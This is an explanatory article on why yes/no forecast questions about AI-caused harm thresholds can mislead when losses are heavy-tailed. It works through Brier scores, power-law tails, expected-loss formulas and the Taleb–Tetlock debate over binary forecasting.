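# When yes/no forecast questions mislead about heavy-tailed AI harms

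## What are yes/no forecasts and heavy-tailed losses?

A yes/no forecast gives the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Losses are heavy-tailed when a few enormous ones account for much of the total, as with deaths in wars. Many forecasts of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) are yes/no forecasts about heavy-tailed losses, which could range from a few dozen deaths to the deaths of a large part of humanity.

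### Yes/no questions

A typical yes/no question is whether an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked this of AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the general public at 35%.

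Forecasters call this a yes/no question, or a binary question. Its threshold is the level of harm at which the answer becomes yes, here 50 deaths or $100 billion. Any harm beyond that level gets the same answer, so an accident that kills 60 people and one that kills 6 million both count as a yes.

Thresholds differ enormously from one question to the next. The same survey also covered an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has a pair of questions about AI malfunctions before 2032, one with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage and the other with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. In October 2025 the forecasts stood at 80% and 40%. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, another survey of experts, "catastrophic"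 harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The money figure there matches the Forecasting Research Institute's, but the death toll is 20,000 times higher. Taken literally, one threshold equates a death with $2 billion and the other with $100,000. (Probably nobody intended either exchange rate.)

Resolving a question means ruling on its answer once the outcome is known. Metaculus administrators can resolve a yes/no question as Yes, No, Ambiguous (nobody can establish what happened) or Annulled (the facts are clear, but an assumption behind the question turned out false). Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, in that readers should be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether an outcome meets them. "When will the United States collapse?" fails that test because people disagree about what a collapse is. Numerical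 thresholds are appealing largely because people argue much less about whether an accident killed 50 people than about whether it was "major".

### Calibration and the Brier score

When a question resolves clearly, forecasts on it can be scored, which is the purpose of a forecasting tournament. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes these tournaments as competitions on equal terms that show which people, teams or algorithms estimate probabilities most accurately.

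One test of accuracy is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which they give a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. But good calibration can take little skill. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, somebody who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, even though their forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

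The usual remedy is a score that meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A tournament averages it over all of a forecaster's questions. Lower is better. For a forecast of 70%:

- the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- the event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

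Somebody who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, counted the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. On the scale used here, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

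Brier wanted a score that no forecaster could improve by "playing the system", and the algebra shows that his score meets this aim. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and announces f. Their expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The announcement affects only the first term, which is smallest when f = p. So forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe.

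This works best on questions that resolve soon and are neither hopeless nor trivial. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the US intelligence community's tournaments aimed to improve analysts' probability judgements through rapid feedback, so the organisers wanted questions that would resolve clearly in the near future. They also kept to events that expert question writers thought between 10% and 90% likely. They avoided questions such as whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow, which virtually everyone would get right. On more than 400 questions over four years, the superforecasting team's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

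Questions about serious AI harm often fall outside that range. For example, Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) was about whether a major attack before 2025 would make important use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The forecast was 0.4% and the answer was No, which gives a Brier score of 0.000016. A forecast of 2%, five times as high, would have scored 0.0004, which is also nearly perfect.

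The formula also leaves out the size of the event. Its only inputs are the forecast probability and the yes/no outcome, so a given forecast gets the same score whether an accident barely passed the threshold or exceeded it by a factor of a thousand.

### Losses and their tails

To account for the size of a harm, let X be the loss, such as the number of deaths from AI accidents over some period. A loss distribution assigns a probability to each possible value of X. The exceedance probability, P(X > x), is the probability that the loss is larger than x. The expected loss is the average of all possible losses, weighted by their probabilities.

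Suppose there is a 90% chance of no deaths, a 9% chance of 100 deaths and a 1% chance of 10,000. The exceedance probability at 50 deaths is 10%. The expected loss is 0.09 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 109 deaths, and 100 of those 109 come from the least likely outcome.

For any loss that cannot be negative, the expected loss equals the area under the curve of P(X > x) plotted against x. Here the curve is at 10% from 0 to 100 deaths and at 1% from 100 to 10,000, so the area is 10 + 99 = 109 deaths, the same total as before. A yes/no question with a threshold measures the height of this curve at one point.

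How much we can learn from the curve's height at that one point depends on how quickly the curve falls further out, in the tail. Adult height has a thin tail. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives about 180 cm as a typical adult height, and the tallest man on record reached 272 cm, roughly one and a half times that. He was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest man, whereas the largest US city had at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

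Wars, like cities, vary in size far more than people do. In the data that Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, use for wars between states since 1823, the median war killed 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16,634,907, about 2,100 times as many. They note that one war with 500,000 deaths is clearly worse than ten wars with 5,000 deaths each, although a simple count of wars would rank the ten as worse. Conflict researchers nevertheless relied on such counts for a long time, and Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, complained that earlier work mostly recorded whether a war occurred and left out its scale. Deaths from terrorism vary widely too. Across the 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968 in their data, the average toll was 4.35 deaths, and the worst single entry had 2,749.

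*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this pattern by imagining that Americans' heights followed it, with the real average of 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, 10,000 would be as tall as an adult male giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone meeting these people one by one would see long runs of tiny people, then a giant who sharply raised the average height of everyone met so far.

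A distribution of this sort has a heavy tail (or fat tail), meaning that very large losses are common enough to dominate the total. The standard mathematical model is the power law, in which P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−α) once x is above some minimum. The exponent α is the tail index. Each time x grows tenfold, the exceedance probability shrinks by a factor of 10^α, however large x already is. A lower α therefore means a heavier tail. If every loss is at least 1,000 deaths, the probabilities fall like this:

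| Deaths (x) | P(X > x) with α = 2 | P(X > x) with α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 3 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 32 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |

A thin tail falls off faster than a heavy one. The familiar thin-tailed case is the normal distribution, or bell curve, which *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) compares with a power law. Under the bell curve, one observation in 10 lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 10,000 lies more than 3.71 above it, so an event a thousand times rarer is less than three times as far from the mean. Under a power law with a tail index of 1.1, one observation in 10 is more than 8.1 times the minimum, and one in 10,000 is more than 4,328 times the minimum.

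The tail index α also determines whether the expected loss is finite. It is finite when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise unless something caps the losses. With α = 2, each tenfold range of x adds a tenth as much area under the curve as the range below it, so the total converges quickly. With α = 0.5, each range adds about three times as much as the one below, so the total grows without limit.

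Wars appear to fall below that line. Clauset fitted a power law to the 51 largest of the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and obtained an exponent of 1.53. That exponent describes the probability density. The tail index, which describes the probability of exceeding a given level, is one less, or about 0.53. (Papers use α for both, which causes confusion.) With an index of 0.53, wars above a given level are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that level.

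Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years and found a tail so heavy that the mean at first appeared infinite. Since no conflict can kill more people than are alive, they then capped the losses at the world's population, which makes the mean finite. Their estimate of the mean was still at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded conflicts. With a tail like this, the historical average tends to be too low, since the rare events that would raise it may not have happened yet.

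A heavy tail need not follow a power law exactly, and there is the least data on the largest events, which matter most. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warn that researchers can rarely, if ever, be certain that a quantity follows a power law. Wars fit one well by the usual statistical tests, meaning that the data do not rule the model out.

### "Will it happen?" and "how much?"

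The dispute is about whether a good forecast of whether an event will happen helps someone who must bear the loss, however large it is. An insurer that covers AI accidents has to pay for the whole loss, and a health ministry has to treat all of the injured. Taleb likens a yes/no bet on a "disaster" to a health insurance policy that pays one fixed sum if the customer is "very ill", whatever the illness. Taleb and Tetlock agreed in a 2013 paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, that yes/no bets capture most real-world exposures poorly. They have since drawn opposite conclusions about the value of yes/no forecasts, and Tetlock and colleagues maintain that better probabilities and protection against extreme losses are complementary goals.

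The question arises for AI in three places. Forecasting platforms and expert surveys publish probabilities that some harm will pass a threshold. AI companies and lawmakers set risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability and severity of harm they will accept. Developers also rely on evaluation gates, which are test results that determine whether they may release a model or must first add safeguards. A gate often gives only a pass or a fail, with no probability.

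## Why can one probability go with very different expected losses?

Exceedance curves that pass through the same point can have very different areas under them, and so very different expected losses. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an accident kills more than 1,000 people. If every such accident killed 1,001 people, these accidents would add about 10 deaths to the expected loss. If every one killed all 8 billion or so people alive, they would add about 80 million. The 1% forecast is compatible with both figures and anything in between, depending on how death tolls above 1,000 are distributed.

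### The formula

Let K be the threshold and P_K the exceedance probability P(X > K). The threshold product is K × P_K, which here is 1,000 × 1% = 10 deaths. It equals the expected loss from outcomes above K only if none of those outcomes is noticeably worse than K.

To get the correct figure, split each loss above K into the first K deaths and the excess. An accident that kills 5,000 people splits into 1,000 and 4,000. The first part occurs whenever the loss passes the threshold, so it contributes K·P_K. For the excess, count the deaths one at a time. The 1,001st death happens only if the loss is more than 1,000, the 1,002nd only if it is more than 1,001, and so on. The expected excess is therefore the sum of all the exceedance probabilities from K upward. For a continuous loss the sum becomes an integral, and the result is the formula that Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability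 Conflation*, put at the centre of their argument:

expected loss from outcomes above K = K·P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with x running from K to infinity

The previous section's example had a 9% chance of 100 deaths and a 1% chance of 10,000. With K = 50, the exceedance probability is 10%, so the threshold product is 5 deaths. The curve stays at 10% from 50 to 100 deaths, which adds 5, and at 1% from 100 to 10,000 deaths, which adds 99. The expected loss is therefore 109 deaths, almost 22 times the threshold product.

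Taleb gives the example of the bank Morgan Stanley, which correctly predicted a real estate crisis but misjudged its size. In 2007 the bank wanted protection against a "collapse" in real estate, and it took a position that would gain from a mild decline and lose heavily from a large one. The decline was large, and the bank lost $10 billion.

### Thin tails and power laws

Dividing the correct figure by the threshold product gives the average size of losses above K as a multiple of K. If the ratio is 2, the average loss above the threshold is twice as large as the threshold. Banks call the average loss beyond such a point "expected shortfall".

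For thin tails, the average loss among events that exceed a threshold K, divided by K, approaches 1 as K rises. Taleb places the exponential distribution on the border between thin and fat tails. If losses follow this distribution with a mean of 100 deaths, the average excess over any threshold is also 100 deaths, so the ratio is 1.1 at K = 1,000 and 1.01 at K = 10,000. The normal distribution's tail falls faster, so its average excess shrinks as K grows.

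Under a power law the excess grows along with the threshold. Above K, the exceedance probability is P_x = P_K·(K/x)^α. If α is above 1, the integral of this from K to infinity is K·P_K/(α − 1). Adding the threshold product gives

K·P_K + K·P_K/(α − 1) = K·P_K·α/(α − 1)

so the ratio is α/(α − 1). It is 2 at α = 2, 3 at α = 1.5 and 101 at α = 1.01. K has dropped out, which means that a higher threshold does nothing to bring the threshold product closer to the truth.

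Taleb tabulates the ratio for a normal distribution and for a power law with α = 1.1. The last column of the table below gives the expected loss from outcomes beyond each threshold under the power law, in multiples of the smallest possible loss.

| Exceedance probability | Ratio, normal distribution | Ratio, power law | Expected loss beyond the threshold, power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 1.36 | 11 | 8.92 |
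| 1 in 100 | 1.14 | 11 | 7.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.08 | 11 | 5.87 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.06 | 11 | 4.76 |

The last column seems to me the most striking of the four. The probability falls a thousandfold from top to bottom, but the expected loss beyond the threshold falls by less than half.

 The mean of the whole distribution is 11, so the rarest 1 in 10,000 outcomes account for 43% of it.

The more familiar "80/20" rule, named after Vilfredo Pareto's finding that 20% of Italians owned 80% of the land, corresponds to α = 1.16. At that value, the ratio is just above 7.

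Taleb built these tables to challenge the finding in psychology that people overestimate the probability of rare dangers such as botulism and tornadoes. He argues that people may not separate how likely a danger is from how bad it is. At α = 1.1, someone who wanted the threshold product to match the expected loss would have to give a 1-in-100 event a probability of 11%, and a 1-in-10 event an impossible 110%. The tables show how large this correction would be, but they aren't evidence that people make it.

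The ratio α/(α − 1) is standard in insurance mathematics. Charpentier and Flachaire (2019) also derive it in *Pareto models for risk management*, but warn that real distributions follow a strict power law only very far into the tail, perhaps beyond the 99.9th percentile. Below that point, a common alternative is the generalized Pareto distribution, which has a separate scale parameter σ. If it starts at u, the average loss above K is α/(α − 1) times K, plus (σ − u)/(α − 1). With α = 2, u = 1,000 and σ = 5,000, the average loss above 1,000 is 6,000, or six times the threshold, while the average loss above 100,000 is 204,000, close to the factor of 2 given by α/(α − 1). So α/(α − 1) can be quite inaccurate at a low threshold even when the tail index is right.

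### Three hazards with the same probability

Three hypothetical hazards each have a 1% chance of killing more than 1,000 people. Above 1,000 deaths, their death tolls follow power laws with α = 2, 1.1 and 0.5, and none can kill more than 8 billion. If a yes/no question asked whether a hazard would kill more than 1,000 people, the correct forecast would be 1% for all three.

With a cap H, the integral stops at H and comes to K·P_K·(1 − (K/H)^(α−1))/(α − 1). Here K·P_K is 10 deaths and K/H is 0.000000125. The expected deaths from outcomes above the threshold are:

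- α = 2: 10 + 10 × (1 − 0.000000125)/1 ≈ 20
- α = 1.1: 10 + 10 × (1 − 0.204)/0.1 ≈ 90
- α = 0.5: 10 + 10 × (2,828 − 1)/0.5 ≈ 56,600

(Accidents that kill 1,000 people or fewer would add to each total, and the 1% forecast carries no information about them.)

The third hazard is about 2,800 times as bad as the first. Almost all of the difference comes from accidents far above the threshold:

| α | Chance of more than 1 million deaths | Expected deaths | Share from accidents with more than 1 million deaths |
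| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 20 | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | about 1 in 200,000 | 90 | 39% |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 3,200 | 56,600 | 99.5% |

The typical accident differs much less. Among accidents that pass the threshold, the median death toll is about 1,400 for the first hazard, 1,900 for the second and 4,000 for the third. Someone who had seen only one or two such accidents would struggle to tell which hazard they were facing.

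That matters because even a small chance of a low α can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance that a hazard's α is 2 and a 10% chance that it is 0.5. The expected loss is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 56,600, or nearly 5,700 deaths, and all but 18 of them come from the less likely possibility. Taleb proves more generally that, for α above 1, uncertainty about α widens the gap between the threshold product and the correct figure, because α/(α − 1) rises ever more steeply as α falls.

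### What the cap does

A pure power law gives some probability to losses of any size, including impossibly large ones. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) treats this as a practical problem for insurers and discusses cutting the distribution off at a maximum. The mean is then finite, because an average can't exceed the largest possible value.

But a finite mean can depend almost entirely on the largest outcomes. For the hazard with α = 0.5, half of the expected deaths come from the single outcome in which everyone dies, with a probability of about 1 in 283,000. The expected loss also depends heavily on the cap. If the worst possible accident killed 8 million people instead of 8 billion, the expected loss would fall from 56,600 to about 1,800. For the hazard with α = 2, it would stay at 20.

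How one applies the cap matters too. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, distinguish three methods:

- **Pile up the excess at the cap.** Any accident that the power law would make larger than 8 billion deaths kills exactly 8 billion. The calculation above works this way and gives 56,600.
- **Truncate.** Rule out everything beyond the cap and rescale the remaining probabilities. With the chance of passing 1,000 deaths still at 1%, the expected loss is about 28,300.
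- **Transform smoothly.** Stretch the scale so that the cap moves off to infinity, fit an ordinary power law there, and convert back. This gives about 50,100.

Taleb and Cirillo prefer the smooth method because truncation cuts the distribution off abruptly at the cap. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses the smooth method for pandemics. In this example, the choice of method changes the expected loss by a factor of two, although all three methods use the same tail index, cap and 1% probability.

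Some statisticians prefer to keep the infinite mean. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) accept that the amount of money in the world is finite, but point out that infinite-mean models often fit the data better. They warn that imposing a bound "may give varying or even misleading results".

However, a distribution with an infinite mean can have a modest mean once a cap is added. Chen and Wang discuss the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. If the bank can pay no more than $8 billion, the expected payoff is about $34. Similarly, a fourth hazard with α = 1 and the same cap of 8 billion deaths would have an expected loss of about 170. The very large expected losses appear when α is well below 1.

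### When more uncertainty lowers the probability

A hazard can become worse while its probability of passing the threshold falls. Taleb gives an example using a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that bell curve, σ, measures the uncertainty. Taleb holds the mean loss fixed as σ changes and puts the threshold at the mean.

Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The probability of passing the threshold is then Φ(−σ/2), and the expected loss from outcomes above it is the mean multiplied by Φ(σ/2). (The paper misprints the centre of the bell curve. The results require it to be ln m − σ²/2, where m is the mean loss.) With a mean of 1,000 deaths:

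| σ | Probability of more than 1,000 deaths | Expected deaths from those outcomes | Average deaths when the threshold is passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31% | 691 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 16% | 841 | 5,300 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 977 | 43,000 |

If the mean stays at 1,000 deaths while a few outcomes become enormous, most outcomes have to become smaller. The median falls from about 600 deaths at σ = 1 to less than one at σ = 4. Someone following only the yes/no forecast would see the probability drop from 31% to 2.3% and might conclude that the hazard had become much less dangerous.

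The probability of passing a threshold can fall as the tail risk grows, but this isn't a general rule. The example fixes the total expected loss at 1,000 deaths in every row, so only the part above the threshold rises. If the threshold were 10,000 deaths, the probability of passing it would rise from 0.25% to 1.6% as σ went from 1 to 2, then fall to 0.5% at σ = 4. If the median stayed fixed instead of the mean, more uncertainty would raise both the expected loss and the probability of passing any threshold above the median.

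### From errors in probability to errors in loss

So far the 1% has been exactly right. Taleb and colleagues ask what happens when it contains some error and somebody wants to know which loss it corresponds to, as in "how bad is the 1-in-100 accident?" (Banks call the answer value at risk.)

They assume the tail is a power law, so that P_K = (L/K)^α for some constant L. Solving for K gives K = L·P_K^(−1/α). Halving the probability therefore multiplies the loss K by 2^(1/α), which is about 1.4 at α = 2 and 4 at α = 0.5.

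They also assume that the uncertain probability follows a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). The smaller a is, the more weight the distribution puts near zero. The matching loss goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero, so its average is finite only if α is greater than 1/a.

In the simplest case, a = b = 1 and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average matching loss is then infinite for any α of 1 or less. When α = 1, this is the fact that 1/U has an infinite mean if U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Chen and Wang use this fact to show that infinite means are not exotic.

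A more realistic case has a = 1 and b = 99, so the probability averages 1% with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. Suppose a probability of exactly 1% corresponds to 1,000 deaths. With α = 2, the average matching loss is about 1,800 deaths. With α = 0.5, the average is infinite if losses have no upper limit, and about 5.6 million deaths if they are capped at 8 billion.

Taleb and colleagues summarise this as a "small and controlled" error in the probability and an infinite error in the loss. An error of 1 percentage point is small in absolute terms, but here it is as large as the estimate. The result also depends on how much weight lies near zero. With a = 3 and b = 297, the mean is still 1% and the standard deviation is about 0.6 points, but the average matching loss at α = 0.5 drops from infinity to about 4,500 deaths. Few forecasters could say which of these two Beta distributions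 better describes their uncertainty.

The explosion also occurs only in going from a probability to a loss. If the threshold is fixed and the shape of the tail is known, the expected loss above the threshold is proportional to P_K, so a 10% error in the probability produces a 10% error in the expected loss. In practice, the shape of the tail is usually unknown. Taleb and colleagues conclude that skill at predicting P_K "provides no information" on the expected loss above K, which Tetlock and colleagues would not accept.

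## Are probability forecasts still useful when losses are heavy-tailed?

A good probability forecast narrows the range of plausible expected losses, but it may do so only slightly when losses are heavy-tailed. Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock, who started out as co-authors, disagreed from 2013 to 2023 about how useful that narrowing is. Taleb is a former options trader who studies extreme events, and Tetlock is the psychologist whose research programme identified the superforecasters.

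### The joint paper

In 2013 Taleb and Tetlock distinguished "binaries", which resolve as yes or no, from "vanilla" exposures, which can take many values. They wrote that extreme events and model errors can ruin a vanilla prediction but hardly affect a binary one, and that decision-makers often confuse the two. A longer extract, Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, gives the First World War as an example. A few observers saw that Europe's great powers might go to war, but almost nobody foresaw that the war would kill twenty million people.

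Tetlock and Taleb later disagreed about what their paper meant. In 2022, Tetlock and colleagues cited it as an acknowledgement that their research and Taleb's were complementary. Taleb and colleagues replied in 2023 that its message was "the exact opposite", and that this was why Taleb had refused to join the US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments.

Neither the abstract nor the extract uses the word "complementary". Both warn against treating a binary forecast as if it covered a vanilla exposure, and the abstract adds that hedging one with the other can be disastrous. These warnings rule out substituting a probability for an estimate of the loss, but a reader could accept them and still want both. Tetlock's reply is also inconsistent on this point, because elsewhere it describes the 2013 paper as a failed attempt to integrate the two approaches.

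Tetlock may have been thinking of a different text. In Twitter posts from 2020, he linked to an unfinished 2013 draft in which he and Taleb had "almost converged". The draft placed events on a continuum of predictability, from black swans to white ones. In one post Tetlock blamed their break on Taleb's refusal to put probabilities on tail risks, and in another on Taleb's behaviour on Twitter.

### Taleb's case against single numbers

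The argument resumed during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many research groups published a single number as their forecast of its toll. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) criticised both these groups and the critics who mocked their numbers for turning out wrong. They argued that a single number would have described the pandemic poorly even if it had turned out right.

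Their reason is that averages settle very slowly under heavy tails. For a tail index α of about 1.13, they calculate that an average would need 10^14 observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. As a rule of thumb, they treat anything with α below 2.5 as impossible to forecast in practice. They estimate that α for pandemic deaths is below 1, which means there is no finite mean unless deaths are capped.

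An exceedance probability, the chance that a loss passes a set threshold, is much easier to estimate than the average loss. Suppose 1% of accidents kill more than 1,000 people. In a record of 10,000 accidents, the observed share would typically be within about 0.1 percentage points of the truth, however deadly the worst accidents were. Each accident counts as 0 or 1, so none can move the share by more than 0.01 percentage points. One more accident could multiply the average death toll in the same record.

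Taleb and his co-authors think many forecasters choose yes/no questions because they are easier. They called superforecasting a "masquerade" because, in their view, Tetlock was using sports-like tournaments to estimate the tail. They would instead use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the largest observations. They would rather study the tail index because it can often be estimated fairly well even when the mean can't.

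They also argue for acting before all the data are available. For example, a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off while the plane is still on the ground, and more uncertainty makes that decision easier. They limit this advice to systemic risks in which harm multiplies, such as epidemics, where one infection causes others. It doesn't cover car crashes, because one crash rarely causes a chain of others.

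Taleb and his co-authors also distinguish warnings from forecasts. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, warned that infections could reach 100,000 a day. They read this as a statement of what might happen if nobody acted, so a lower count after people had acted would not have proved him wrong.

### Tetlock's defence

Tetlock and colleagues replied that they had never set out to estimate tail risks. Their tournaments kept to near-term questions about events with probabilities between 10% and 90%. Typical questions concerned whether the Assad regime would fall in 2013, the gap between German and Spanish bond yields, and casualties in naval clashes in the South China Sea.

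They accept that such clashes look trivial next to a war between China and the United States, which they say could kill 600 million people. But small clashes may be early signs of a large war. They compare Taleb's dismissal to rejecting a method that improves eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away.

Their more formal argument uses signal detection theory, which measures how well someone can tell signals from noise. In this theory, a forecaster sounds an alarm whenever their suspicion rises above some cutoff. The hit rate is the share of events for which the alarm sounds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events for which it sounds. Lowering the cutoff raises both rates.

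Skill is the distance d′ between the forecaster's average suspicion before real events and before non-events, measured in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a bell curve in both cases and the cutoff is c standard deviations above the non-event average, then

hit rate = Φ(d′ − c) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−c)

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Tetlock and colleagues set d′ at 1 for superforecasters and 0.5 for regular forecasters. The curves are hypothetical, though they consider both values roughly realistic for tournament questions.

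| Hit rate | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, regular forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

(The formula gives 69% where they have 67%.)

On this account, better forecasting reduces the number of false alarms at any given hit rate, while Taleb's warnings give policymakers a reason to choose a higher hit rate and accept more false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers because it is a value judgement.

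The table also suggests that skill helps less at the cautious end, where Taleb wants society to be. Catching 99% of real events would mean almost constant alarms, whoever does the forecasting. False alarms are an even bigger problem when events are rare. If only 100 of 100,000 situations were truly dangerous, then at a 50% hit rate both groups would catch 50 of them, but superforecasters would raise about 16,000 false alarms and regular forecasters about 31,000. Halving the false alarms would be a real gain if superforecasters kept the same advantage on rare events, but these curves come from questions about common ones.

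This framework also leaves out size, so a missed skirmish and a missed world war each count as one miss. Taleb and colleagues reject it for roughly this reason, saying that "false positives" make sense in medicine but not in insurance, where decisions depend on the whole distribution of losses.

### Does precaution need a probability?

Tetlock and colleagues argue that any precautionary policy depends on an implicit probability judgement, because nobody can prepare for every conceivable catastrophe and somebody has to decide which ones to ignore. Without a way to sort them, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology. Their examples are genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole.

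Probability forecasts can still help people decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise happens with probability p. On average, it pays for itself if p is greater than C/L. If the precaution costs $1 billion and the loss would be $1 trillion, the threshold is 0.1%. Anyone who uses this rule and rejects the precaution is implicitly treating p as lower than 0.1%.

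Taleb's restriction to risks that multiply includes epidemics and excludes car crashes without using probabilities, but it doesn't distinguish among the risks that remain. A new virus and a black hole could both, in principle, kill everyone. Most people would spend far more on preventing the virus, and the obvious reason is that they think it is more likely.

However, a very rough probability may be enough to decide whether to take a precaution. If acting early sacrifices little and the possible loss is enormous, C/L is tiny, and we only need to be confident that p is above it. A traveller who leaves the plane doesn't need to know whether the chance of a crash is 2% or 20%. The estimate has to be better when the precaution requires a large sacrifice, such as giving up a useful technology.

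The two sides chose very different examples of a better forecast. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in 2019 if warnings had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask whether it would matter in practice if the estimated chance of conflict in the South China Sea went from 15% to 17%. By the rule above, a new forecast changes the decision only if C/L lies between the old probability and the new one. Many precautions could have a C/L between 1% and 10%, but few will have one between 15% and 17%. If the shape of the tail stays the same, the expected loss rises tenfold in the pandemic example and by 13% in the South China Sea example.

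Both are thought experiments. Taleb and colleagues also asked for proof that better probabilities bring real benefits to decision-makers, which seems fair. Lower Brier scores alone don't provide that proof.

### What Tetlock concedes

Tetlock and colleagues say there are good statistical reasons to expect their forecasting methods to help less as events become rarer, with the benefit eventually falling towards zero. They don't know how quickly this happens, and they doubt that Taleb knows either. When they wrote, nobody had tested whether their selection and training could produce teams able to handle tail risks.

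Testing this is slow because rare events provide little feedback. If a forecaster answers 400 independent questions, about as many as in the original tournaments, and each event has a 0.1% chance of happening, there is a 67% chance that none of them happens. In that case, a forecaster who answered 0% every time would get a perfect score. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that it might take centuries to find out who is well calibrated on such questions.

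Long horizons add a further difficulty. *Long range subjective probability* contrasts "Radical Skepticism" about long-range forecasts with "Moderate Meliorism", and notes that many scholars expect predictability to decline, often steeply, as small errors compound over time. Some AI questions run to 2050, much further ahead than the tournament questions did.

Tetlock and colleagues also agree that a study of a war with millions of deaths would need forecasts of the whole distribution and scoring rules that severely penalize forecasters who dismiss rare events. The two sides are therefore closer than their language suggests on the need for different tools in the tail.

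### Does a probability carry "no information" about the loss?

If P_K is the probability that the loss exceeds K, and H is the largest possible loss, then the expected loss from events above K lies between K·P_K and H·P_K. For example, a 10% chance of more than 1 million deaths means at least 100,000 expected deaths. Taleb and colleagues' claim that skill at predicting P_K gives no information about the expected loss above K is therefore false if taken literally.

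How much these limits help depends on the threshold. If deaths are capped at 8 billion, the upper limit is 8 million times the lower one for a threshold of 1,000 deaths, but only ten times for a threshold of 800 million. So a yes/no forecast about the death of a tenth of humanity narrows the range for the expected loss above its threshold much more than a forecast about 1,000 deaths does.

Another counterexample comes from Taleb's own mathematics. As the previous section showed, when the shape of the tail is known, the expected loss above K is proportional to P_K, so the probability is the only other thing we need to calculate that loss.

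The shape of the tail is usually uncertain too. The expected loss above K equals P_K × A, where P_K is the probability that the loss exceeds K and A is the average loss when it does. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (a factor of 10) for P_K and three for A. If the two are unrelated, the uncertainty about the expected loss is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16 orders of magnitude. A perfect forecast of P_K would reduce that to 3, while perfect knowledge of A would reduce it to 1.

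Taleb is nearly right in this illustration, because perfect skill at the yes/no question removes only about 5% of the uncertainty. It would remove 29% if P_K and A were equally uncertain.

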